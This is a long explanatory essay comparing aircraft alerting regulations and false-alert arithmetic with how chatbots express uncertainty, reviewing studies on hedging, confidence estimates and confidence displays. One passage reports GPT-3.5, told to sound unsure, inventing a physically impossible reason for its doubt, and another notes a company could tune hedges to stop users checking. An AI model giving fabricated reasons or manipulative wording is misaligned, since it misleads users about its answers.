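The House committee's preliminary report described the alert as not safety-critical, but criticised Boeing for delivering aircraft that did not match their certified design. In *US House Transportation Committee Preliminary Report into Boeing 737 MAX*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Kinalzyk (2020) questioned the committee's description of the alert, arguing that other messages about speed and altitude hid the root cause. The objection is persuasive because a message can be unnecessary for flying the aircraft and still be the quickest way to find a dangerous fault.

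### Warnings, cautions and advisories

In the United States, section 25.1322 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) sets out when and how the cockpit of a large aircraft should alert its crew. Its European counterpart, CS 25.1322, is nearly identical. The version in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) dates from November 2010, after the Air France crash. The previous version had not changed since 1977 and dealt mainly with coloured lights.

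The rule ranks alerts by how soon the crew must respond:

| Level | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not necessarily at once | Possibly, later | Any except red or green |

A stall warning belongs at the top of the alert ranking because waiting makes recovery harder. A fault that can wait until the aircraft is under control might be a caution. This ranking separates seriousness from urgency, since a serious problem that can wait an hour does not need to interrupt a landing.

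Every alert must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, if anything. Crews must be able to notice and understand it in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts occur together. Manufacturers may have to demonstrate likely combinations of alerts during testing, according to a guide to these rules from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013). The guide also advises manufacturers to word messages so that they lead the crew to the correct checklist. On the Air France flight, the message screen listed several consequences of the speed fault but nothing that led to the unreliable-airspeed checklist.

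Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The A330's stall warning combined a voice with a light, but the light was not specific to a stall. An alert can therefore address two senses but convey the useful information through only one. The BEA thought the lack of a visual sign specific to a stall mattered on an aircraft whose pilots rely so heavily on their screens.

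An alert must also end when its cause does. This sensible rule leads pilots to take silence as a sign that the problem is over, so the system has to detect when the cause has gone. The U.S. Department of Transportation's guide uses a stall warning as its example of a sound that should continue until the condition ends.

### False alerts, nuisance alerts and predictable equipment

The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts. A false alert results from a failure in the alerting system, such as a broken sensor. A nuisance alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, even though the system is working as designed. Many pilots would call a stall warning a nuisance if it sounded for half a second because turbulence briefly pushed the aircraft past its stall threshold.

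Section 25.1322 requires manufacturers to design alerts to minimise the effects of both kinds and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, but it sets no maximum percentage for either kind. In its 2009 proposal for the rule, the FAA stated that conditions the crew does not need to know about should not trigger an alert.

If a faulty alert keeps distracting the crew, they must have a way to silence it. The control must not be so convenient that a pilot could press it by accident or habit, and the cockpit must then show clearly that the alert is off. This last requirement covers alerts that the crew silences, but its reasoning applies equally to the A330's stall warning, which the software silenced without showing that it was off.

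Section 25.1302 covers cockpit equipment more generally. Europe adopted it in 2007 and the United States in 2013. Equipment must give pilots the information they need for their tasks, in a clear form, and let them see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. Any behaviour that matters to flying must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must help them manage mistakes that a manufacturer could reasonably expect.

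A display can follow fixed logic and still fail this test in practice. An engineer who knew about the 60-knot limit could have predicted when the A330's stall warning would stop, but the pilots' manuals did not explain how the warning worked. The returning flight-director bars raise the same problem, and the BEA questioned whether they should reappear automatically. The A330 entered service in the 1990s, well before either rule took its present form, so these comparisons do not show that Airbus broke the rules.

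### Why a good detector can give mostly false alerts

Rare faults make false alerts hard to avoid. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of these faults. It also gives a false alert on only one in every 1,000 flights without the fault. Over a million flights, the results would be approximately:

| | Flights | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 100 | 99 | 1 |
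| No fault | 999,900 | 1,000 | 998,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts, or 9%, are true, even though the detector is right on 99.9% of all flights, because there are so many more flights without the fault than with it. Catching the last missed fault would hardly change that percentage. For half of the alerts to be true, the rate of false alerts would have to fall tenfold, to about one in 10,000 flights.

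A pilot who experienced several of these alerts would probably learn to doubt them, and would usually be right. But a 9% chance of a deadly fault still justifies a quick, low-risk response. If briefly lowering the nose loses a little height and ignoring a real stall destroys the aircraft, the pilot should lower the nose even though the alert is probably false. Airlines therefore train pilots to make some responses by reflex, before deciding whether they believe the alarm.

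Engineers can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold or requiring better data, but either change may cause the system to miss real faults. For example, the 60-knot limit prevented some false stall warnings by rejecting unreliable angle-of-attack readings, but it also suppressed a true warning in an extreme stall.

### How far the rules fit chatbots

A chatbot maker could easily copy the colours and ranks of cockpit alerts, but most of its users would lack a pilot's training. The three pilots on the Air France flight had more than 20,000 flying hours between them and had passed their regular checks. Section 25.1302 is written for qualified crew members whose training covers the equipment. The man asking about ibuprofen in the first section has had no such training, and may never have seen the chatbot express doubt before. Any alert that depends on a rehearsed response will probably work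 less well for him than for a pilot.

A chatbot user with a question about a packet of medicine has more time than a pilot, who has seconds to respond to a stall. The user can put the packet down and ring a pharmacist. A red warning that requires immediate action would therefore rarely suit a chatbot's answer, except when, for example, someone describes an overdose. Most doubtful answers would need something closer to an advisory or a caution, with a suggestion of what to check.

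Deciding when the alert should appear is harder. An aircraft's computers can compare three speeds, or react when the measured speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, as the A330's do. There is no similar measurement for whether a sentence is false. "Ibuprofen is usually fine with blood-pressure tablets" might be acceptable advice for one person and dangerous for another, depending on which tablets they take and how well their kidneys work.

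A chatbot maker could set a threshold on the model's confidence, but the confidence figure and the answer may both be wrong. The maker could also have the model generate several answers and flag any disagreement, as an aircraft does with its sensors. That would catch some mistakes, but answers from one model can all contain the same error. Similarly, the A330 had three probes to protect against the failure of any one of them, but ice affected all three at once.

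The false-alert arithmetic also changes for chatbots, because wrong answers may be far more common than aircraft faults. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a checker flags 70 of those along with 180 of the 900 right ones. Although mistakes are common, only 28% of the flagged answers are wrong, because the checker is much weaker than the aircraft's detector. The other 30 wrong answers are among the 750 unflagged ones, which look safe.

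A user who trusted every unflagged answer would therefore be wrong 4% of the time. That might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for doses of medicine. A general notice under every reply that AI can make mistakes does not solve this, just as an overall reliability figure did not solve it for the icing aid. The notice is always there, so it cannot work as an alert in the sense of section 25.1322.

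The lesson about silence carries over more easily because it does not depend on training. If a chatbot can check only some of its answers against a medical database, checked and unchecked answers may both appear without a flag. The interface should mark the unchecked ones so that the man with the tablets does not mistake a missing check for a successful one.

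## Chatbots that say "I'm not sure"

Most chatbot answers express no doubt, so users judge for themselves how confident the system is, as they often do with other people. A friend who answers at once, for example, sounds surer than one who hesitates.

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested whether people judge a machine's confidence the same way they judge a person's. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched another person and a "robot" decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The same formulas generated both sets of choices, so the robot was no faster or more accurate than the person.

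Participants rated quick choices as more confident than slow ones. They also gave higher ratings when the pattern was easier to see, provided the choice was right. These cues are sensible, since people really are more confident in those cases. But participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46, even though both performed the same.

The gap remained when Colombatto and Fleming called the machine a computer algorithm. It was smaller, 63 against 59, when the task was to pick the country with the larger or smaller population, and it disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face. They suspected that people were relying on beliefs about what machines are good at. To test this, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, but people still rated the one that had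 been more accurate at first as more confident, by 59 to 55.

In another of the experiments, participants could change their choice after seeing an adviser's. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched more often if they believed the adviser was an algorithm.

These machines only picked between options rather than writing sentences. Speed is also a worse cue with a chatbot, because its delay may depend on how busy the company's computers are. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports that in the response-delay experiment from the first section, people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the chatbot more favourably than those who waited two. The two findings are compatible if a quick answer seems confident and a slow one seems careful, but neither impression shows whether the answer is right.

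### Longer explanations make readers more confident

Chatbot users judge how reliable an answer is mainly from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well that text conveys a model's confidence. They took answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer from its internal probabilities. The 122 participants read the model's explanation, without seeing those probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

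The models' own figures separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on the discrimination measure from the first section. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the others. For GPT-3.5, both groups' estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average.

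In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should. But it also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

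Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to easier questions would expect better, which may account for some of the overconfidence. It doesn't explain the length effect, which appeared when the same questions came with explanations of different lengths. The models are now several generations old, but there is no obvious reason why readers would stop treating length as evidence when they use newer ones.

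### A test of worded doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of whether people act differently when an AI's answer expresses doubt. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most of them could not answer unaided. Participants could use any source they liked. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, adapted from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

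Kim and colleagues compared four groups. One saw no AI answers, and another saw the AI's answers unaltered. For the third, half the answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the fourth, half opened with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The phrases were assigned at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

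| Group | People | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubt | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person doubt raised accuracy by about nine points compared with the AI that expressed no doubt, a statistically significant difference. Impersonal doubt raised it by four points, which was not significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two doubt groups, so these results don't show that first-person phrasing improves accuracy more. The clearest difference between the two groups was that people were less willing to use the system again after first-person doubt.

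The group without AI did best and spent less time on each question. We can't infer much about real search engines from this result, because half of the system's answers were deliberately wrong. But in this experiment, expressing uncertainty only reduced the harm that the system's own answers had caused.

Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the answers that were right and those that were wrong. Since every question was yes or no, anyone who got a question wrong when the AI was wrong had given the same wrong answer as the AI:

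| | Accepted a wrong AI answer | Rejected a right AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Without any AI, people reached the same wrong answers 35.3% of the time. Expressing doubt therefore reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. People in the first-person group also agreed less often with wrong answers that came with no doubt (56.4%, against 67.0% for the AI that never expressed any). Perhaps a system that sometimes expresses doubt makes people more careful with all its answers, but this analysis was exploratory and the difference could be due to chance.

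The right-hand column shows the downside of hedging. When the AI was right, first-person doubt made people reject three more answers in every hundred, and impersonal doubt made them reject nearly twelve more. On these figures, a first-person hedge makes users more accurate overall only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong, because it raises users' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 3.0 points when the AI is right. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%.

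Those percentages are rough, but they show why a good chatbot can't hedge every answer. If 90% of its answers are right, a first-person hedge on all of them would lower its users' accuracy by about two percentage points. Of the answers flagged by the imaginary checker in the previous section, 28% were wrong. That rate would barely justify a first-person hedge and wouldn't justify an impersonal one. The threshold for hedging should be lower for answers about medicines, because a needless call to a pharmacist is much less serious than a harmful dose.

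### What doubt did to source checking

Expressing doubt is most useful if it leads people to better evidence. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that didn't. They also reported relying on the AI's answer less often when it expressed doubt (57.4% compared with 73.2%).

But people in the same group did not open the AI's cited sources more often when it expressed doubt. The estimated share of answers for which they clicked a link was lower, although the difference was not significant. People also overstated how much they read. Across the groups with AI, they said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on the linked sources, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI.

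An AI's expressions of doubt may help only when users have somewhere to check the answer. Steyvers and colleagues' participants also became better at recognising doubtful answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. When they knew an answer was doubtful, they had only their own knowledge to help them find the right one. They went along with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. The man asking about ibuprofen is better placed because he can ring a pharmacist.

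Microsoft now advises designers to express an AI system's uncertainty in the first person, citing Kim and colleagues. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need to be tested with a product's actual users. One of its examples, "I am 60% confident that…", is in the first person, but Kim and colleagues did not test phrases of that kind.

### How to estimate a model's confidence

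To decide which answers to hedge, a designer needs an estimate of the model's confidence in each one. There are four main ways to get this estimate.

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, these probabilities give a direct estimate of the model's confidence in each answer. Suppose the model assigns 60% to "A", 15% to "B", 10% to "C", 5% to "D" and the remaining 10% to tokens that are not answers. Excluding the non-answers and rescaling the rest gives a confidence in A of 60/90, or 67%. Steyvers and colleagues used this method for their exam questions.

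The probability a model assigns to its answer is a poor measure of confidence for free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability between them, so a low figure may mean only that the model could have worded its answer differently. For the trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues therefore showed the model each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true". This needs a second query, and the model judges its answer with the same knowledge that produced it. Both methods require access to the probabilities, which outside developers have only if the company provides them.

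Anyone can use the second method, which is to ask the same question several times and see how far the replies agree. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the replies can differ. Suppose ten replies about the year a bridge opened give 1932 six times, 1933 three times and 1931 once. The simplest estimate of confidence in 1932 is 60%. Researchers also use entropy, which measures how scattered the replies are:

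H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits

Entropy would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and about 3.3 if all ten were different. For longer answers, a program has to group the replies by meaning, and it can make mistakes. Generating ten replies also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time gets a perfect score.

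The third method is to ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a percentage. This is easy and works with any chatbot. But the model produces "80%" in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. According to research that Steyvers and colleagues review, stated figures are less accurate than those calculated from token probabilities. They improve when the prompt asks the model to reason step by step about whether each part of the answer is correct.

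Finally, researchers can examine the activations, long lists of numbers that the model produces as it processes a sentence. A researcher collects statements known to be true or false, records the activations for each, and trains a small program called a probe to tell the two groups apart. Steyvers and colleagues cite work by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) that separated true statements from false ones this way. The method requires access to the model's internals, so in practice only the company that made the model can use it, unless those internals are public. A probe may also learn to detect something that correlates with truth in its training examples, such as how familiar the subject is, and then fail on new subjects.

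None of these methods checks the answer against outside facts. If a model's training text repeats a popular myth about medicines, the token probabilities, repeated answers, stated percentage and probe may all indicate high confidence in the myth.

### Whether the words match the estimate

A good estimate of how likely an answer is to be right helps the reader only if the wording reflects it. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls wording faithful when it conveys as much confidence as the model's own estimate. If repeated replies split evenly between two drugs, "It's definitely the first" is unfaithful even if the first is right. Faithful wording can still mislead the reader, as when a model says "I'm certain" because it estimates a 95% chance that its wrong answer is right.

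Kim and colleagues describe two early studies in which language models' expressions of confidence were poorly calibrated. Mielke and colleagues found that models regularly used phrases like "obviously" and "I'm not sure", but that these didn't reliably indicate whether the answer was right. In the other study, researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to express certainty and doubt, and its calibration was worst when it expressed high certainty.

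Chatbots may also use too few different hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) counted the expressions of doubt in replies from chat models. "I'm not sure" appeared 2,338 times, about three times as often as "I'm not entirely sure". If a chatbot uses the same phrase for every degree of doubt, readers can't tell whether the chance of a mistake is 20% or 70%.

Steyvers and colleagues tried a simple remedy. They set two cut-offs on the model's confidence, with "not sure" below the lower one, "sure" above the upper one and "somewhat sure" in between. They tested this by reanalysing their second experiment, in which the wording had been unrelated to the model's confidence, rather than by recruiting new participants. They kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better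 at separating right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This is good evidence that readers can use faithful wording, but weaker evidence about how they would react to a chatbot that hedged like this every day.

The experiment also showed a less obvious danger, which is that telling a chatbot to hedge can lead it to give a false reason for its doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had the right answer, velocity, but when the prompt told it to be unsure, it justified the doubt by suggesting that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. This explanation would have left a reader who knew no physics with a worse understanding than a plain "I'm not sure".

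The opposite may happen when a model writes without such an instruction. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, the text that follows tends to fit it, so the explanation expresses more confidence than the model had in its choice. They compare this to how people come to overrate an option after choosing it. If they are right, a chatbot should determine how much doubt to express before it writes the explanation. Their method did this, but it required prompting the model twice.

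Training a model to hedge faithfully, or testing whether it does, requires a way of turning hedges into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) built a dataset for this. For each question with a known answer, a language model wrote 50 replies, ten at each of five levels from high confidence down to a refusal to answer. As far as possible, every reply to a question gave the same answer so that only the confidence varied, though a reply that refuses to answer can't also give the answer. People annotated the replies with confidence ratings. Researchers can compare such ratings with a model's internal confidence, or penalize the difference between them in training.

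That doesn't show whether the match would hold on unfamiliar subjects, where a hedge matters most. In May 2026, when *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) appeared, researchers were still asking whether a model's hedges reliably reflect its confidence.

### Why "likely" means different things to different readers

Readers can misunderstand a hedge even when it accurately reflects the chatbot's uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, but few people who see the word in a chatbot's answer know that. One reader may take it to mean slightly better than even odds, and another may take it to mean nearly certain. The subject also affects how people interpret the word. A reader who thinks a side effect is rare may take "likely" less seriously than one who has just had it.

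Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers with different wordings, in a simulated trivia task that did not use real chatbot output:

| Wording | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's…" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's…" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's…" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's…" | 84% |
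| "I am certain it's…" | 96% |

People split almost evenly on whether "I'm pretty sure" was enough. It did much worse than "I'm pretty confident", which most dictionaries would treat as a synonym. The size of the gap is uncertain because the percentages move in steps of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase.

The 4% for "I'm not sure" contrasts sharply with Kim and colleagues' results, where people's final answers matched 73% of the AI answers that opened with first-person doubt. Some of that agreement was coincidence, since people without the AI reached the same answer 58% of the time. But the hedge in Kim and colleagues' study was followed by a fluent paragraph with links, and Steyvers and colleagues found that a long explanation raises people's confidence even when it begins with "I'm not sure". A short expression of doubt may have less effect when a hundred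 confident words follow it.

A chatbot could account for differences between readers by fitting its hedges to each user. The idea goes back at least to *Toward a Universal Translator of Verbal Probabilities*, a 2002 paper by Karelitz and colleagues that Steyvers and colleagues cite. The chatbot might ask each user to place a few phrases on a scale from impossible to certain. Suppose one user puts "likely" at 60% and "very likely" at 80%, while another puts "likely" at 80%. When the model's confidence is 80%, the chatbot would write "very likely" for the first user and "likely" for the second, and both would understand the same thing.

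Such a scale could go out of date or fail to carry over from weather to medicine. A company could also abuse it by choosing words because they make a particular customer stop checking, which would be manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account. One safeguard would be to show users the estimate behind the words, so that they could tell whether the two matched.

### Whether "I'm not sure" implies a mind

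A person who says "I'm not sure" is reporting a state of mind. When a chatbot says it, users may get the impression that somebody is there, weighing the question and answering candidly. Candour is a reason to trust someone, so the phrase could increase trust in the system while lowering trust in the answer. A few participants in Kim and colleagues' study suspected something like this, and one thought the system expressed doubt partly "to appear more human".

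Kim and colleagues checked for this effect and did not find it. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people who saw first-person doubt rated the system 3.00, and those who saw no doubt rated it 3.07. This is only partly reassuring, because the experiment lasted about 20 minutes and, as Kim and colleagues point out, people can treat machines socially without being aware of it, which a questionnaire would miss.

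Leaving out the phrase "I'm not sure" does not stop people from attributing confidence to a machine. Colombatto and Fleming's robot said nothing, and people still rated it as more confident than a human who performed equally well. A chatbot that never says "I'm not sure" therefore probably seems confident to its users rather than neutral.

Impersonal wording avoids "I" but can imply something false. "It's not clear whether you can take ibuprofen with these tablets" suggests that the medical evidence is unsettled, when pharmacists may know the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants interpreted the two wordings somewhat differently. Of those who saw impersonal doubt, 51.5% attributed it to a hard question or to conflicting or unreliable information, compared with 41.3% of those who saw first-person doubt. Only 7.4% attributed it to the limits of the system itself, compared with 20.7%.

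The man with the headache may see no point in ringing anyone if he thinks medicine has no answer, but if he thinks only the chatbot has none, he knows that a pharmacist might. A sentence such as "This answer may be wrong, because it doesn't take account of which tablets you are on" would tell him that the gap is in the chatbot's answer without using "I", though Kim and colleagues did not test such wording.

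## Confidence labels, percentages and sources beside an answer

A chatbot can also show uncertainty outside the text of its answer. The interface might print "Low confidence" or "30%" under a reply, or show a row of icons for the websites used as sources. A percentage is less ambiguous than words, but readers can still disagree about what it measures.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied these displays through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. Four of the six authors worked on it at Meta, which has its own chatbot and so a commercial interest in what makes people trust one. The results don't favour any display by much, so that interest is no reason to dismiss them.

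### What "85% confident" means to users

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI every week or every day. They showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with ratings such as 85% or 30% underneath. Everyone wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had at least four ideas of what the figure would mean. This table applies each idea to an imaginary answer that contains 20 claims:

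| Meaning of "85%" | What it implies about the answer | What a user might do next |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | Of 100 answers with this figure, 85 are right | Decide whether a 15% risk is acceptable |
| Share of the text that is right | 17 claims are right and 3 are wrong | Look for the 3 wrong claims |
| Fidelity to the source | 17 claims match the cited source, which may itself be wrong | Judge the source |
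| Proof of checking | The system has already verified the answer | Nothing |

Only the first meaning matches what researchers mean by confidence when they measure calibration. The last is the most dangerous, because people who hold it treat a warning of a 15% risk as a reason not to check. One interviewee said of a very confident chatbot, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

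Several people switched between meanings during the same interview, so the confusion does not come only from differences between people. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents. A line such as "In tests, 85 of 100 answers with this score were right" would rule out three of the four meanings, but they did not test such wording.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels like "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found the numbers vague, since nothing showed how the system had calculated them.

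The May 2025 survey covered 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Nearly 95% said they checked answers some of the time, and only 14 people said they always did.

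### An experiment with 5,151 people

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person viewed one screenshot of a chatbot conversation on a phone for at least 30 seconds. The user in the screenshot asked one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates when a 4-newton force pushes it across a frictionless surface, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure.

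The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answers told the user to water the plant every day, multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Participants saw the answer with one of six displays:

| Display | High-confidence version | Low-confidence version |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | None | None |
| Label under the answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
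| Separate chat bubble | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons | None | None |
| Source icons and a sentence | Experts agree on this approach | Few sources agree, so double-check |

The rating did not depend on whether the answer was right, so some people saw 85% beside a wrong answer and others saw 30% beside a right one. Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed and how far they would trust the chatbot, on scales from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

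The choice of display made little difference. Before people knew the truth, average accuracy ratings were 3.79 with source icons and 3.66 with percentages, and no two displays differed significantly once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with labels (by 0.13 standard deviations) or source icons (by 0.16) than with percentages, differences so small that the groups' ratings overlapped almost completely. After people learned the truth, trust no longer differed significantly between displays, but it differed by nearly two standard deviations between right and wrong answers.

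That disappearance is weaker evidence against confidence ratings than it seems. A rating helps people guess whether an answer is correct, so they don't need it once they have been told. Chatbot users seldom find out whether an answer is right, at least not before they act.

The comparison between displays also combines each display's high and low versions. If 85% raised trust and 30% lowered it, the effects would partly cancel out and percentages would look useless. Warren and colleagues therefore separately analysed the roughly 4,100 people who saw any confidence rating. These people rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62.

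The ratings moved people in the right direction, but only by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, a weak response to the gap between 85% and 30%. The difference between right and wrong answers was about the same, and participants could judge correctness only from the text and what they already knew. The result combines four ways of showing confidence, and the analysis found no significant difference between them.

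The setting may explain some of the weakness. Participants rated a screenshot and made no decisions, whereas the pilots who benefited from a changing confidence display in the icing experiment had 28 approaches to learn how reliable it was. A person who sees only one rating has no reason to think it is accurate.

Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence ratings had less effect on medical answers, where people say they want them most. The evidence is weak, because they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level in the accuracy ratings. People did trust the medical answers less overall, but those answers told the user to consult a healthcare professional, which may have made people more cautious regardless of the confidence rating.

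On average, trust fell more among people who had seen a high confidence rating than among those who had seen a low one (0.57 points against 0.41, with right and wrong answers combined). An interviewee who imagined a confident mistake said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious ratings may be preferable. But a chatbot that understates its confidence is also miscalibrated, and it leads people to check answers that were right. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort checking takes.

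### When an answer is worth checking

The interviewee who expected to be "very mad" about a confident mistake also said a confidence rating could show "how much research I should put in myself". A percentage can help with that decision if it means the chance that the answer is right. Call that chance p. A user should check the answer when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose acting on a wrong answer would cost $100 and checking costs $5. At 85% confidence, the expected loss from acting without checking is 0.15 × $100 = $15, so the user should check. The break-even point is 95%, so at 97%, where the expected loss is $3, checking costs more than it saves.

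The break-even point rises with the harm a mistake would do. If the harm from getting a film's release date wrong is 10 and the effort of checking is 5, checking is worthwhile only below 50%. If the man with the blood-pressure tablets puts the harm from a bad combination at 1,000 and the effort of calling the pharmacist at 5, he should check any answer below 99.5%, including the 97% one. This helps explain why the same interviewee said that for health, "I would want it to be 100%".

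One argument for percentages over labels is that each user can set a different cut-off. A company that prints "high confidence" has to choose one cut-off for everybody, but 85% may be plenty for a question about a film and far too low for one about tablets.

The rule holds only if the percentage is calibrated. If answers marked 97% are right only 85% of the time, a user who skips the check saves 5 but loses 15 on average. The rule also requires that users who skip the check act on the answer, and that every error causes the same loss.

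The weakest assumption is that checking always finds the error, leads to the right answer and never leads the user to abandon a correct one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, people who did their own research without AI still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. If a check finds an error only half the time, its benefit halves, and the break-even point in the first example falls from 95% to 90%. A user who has only an unreliable check therefore has reason to check less often.

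### One figure for a long answer

The calculation is harder for a long answer, because one percentage covers many claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. An answer with nine certain claims and one that has an 82% chance of being right would show the same percentage.

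If each wrong claim costs 100 and each check costs 5, no claim in the first answer is worth checking, since each carries an expected loss of only 2. In the second answer, the doubtful claim carries an expected loss of 18 and is worth checking. The overall figure does not distinguish the two cases, and a user who responds to it by checking all ten claims spends 50.

*SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for estimating uncertainty in separate passages of an answer. It similarly argues that a single score leaves users to accept or doubt the whole answer, while a score for each passage lets them check specific parts. The obvious way to display these scores is to highlight the doubtful passages.

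### What happens when an interface highlights doubt

The most encouraging result comes from an early search tool built on GPT-3. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to use the tool to choose between pairs of cars based on the ratio of cargo space to length. For some participants, the tool coloured a measurement red if GPT-3 had given it a probability of 50% or less.

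In the last of the three tasks, the tool's first reply often gave the wrong figure for cargo space. Without highlighting, 26% of people chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw red for doubtful figures and green for high-confidence ones. The improvement came largely from people who saw the red and searched again.

Those conditions were nearly ideal, however. Spatharioti and colleagues had set up the task so that the mistake would tend to appear in red, and had given the tool the correct measurements for every later search. The highlights distinguished correct from incorrect information well, and users could check an answer easily and reliably. Outside the laboratory, asking the same model again may produce the same mistake.

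Results were more mixed when people had to reason about the answer themselves. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult logic questions from the US law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. People answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. One version of the advice coloured words pink or red when the model had given them a low probability.

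On the logic questions, when the advice was wrong and differed from people's own answers, highlighting raised the share who correctly rejected it from 44% to 62%. When the advice was right, the share who switched to it fell from 66% to 52%, but this change was not statistically significant. In the jar task, highlighting significantly reduced how often people almost completely adopted better advice, from 47% to 30%.

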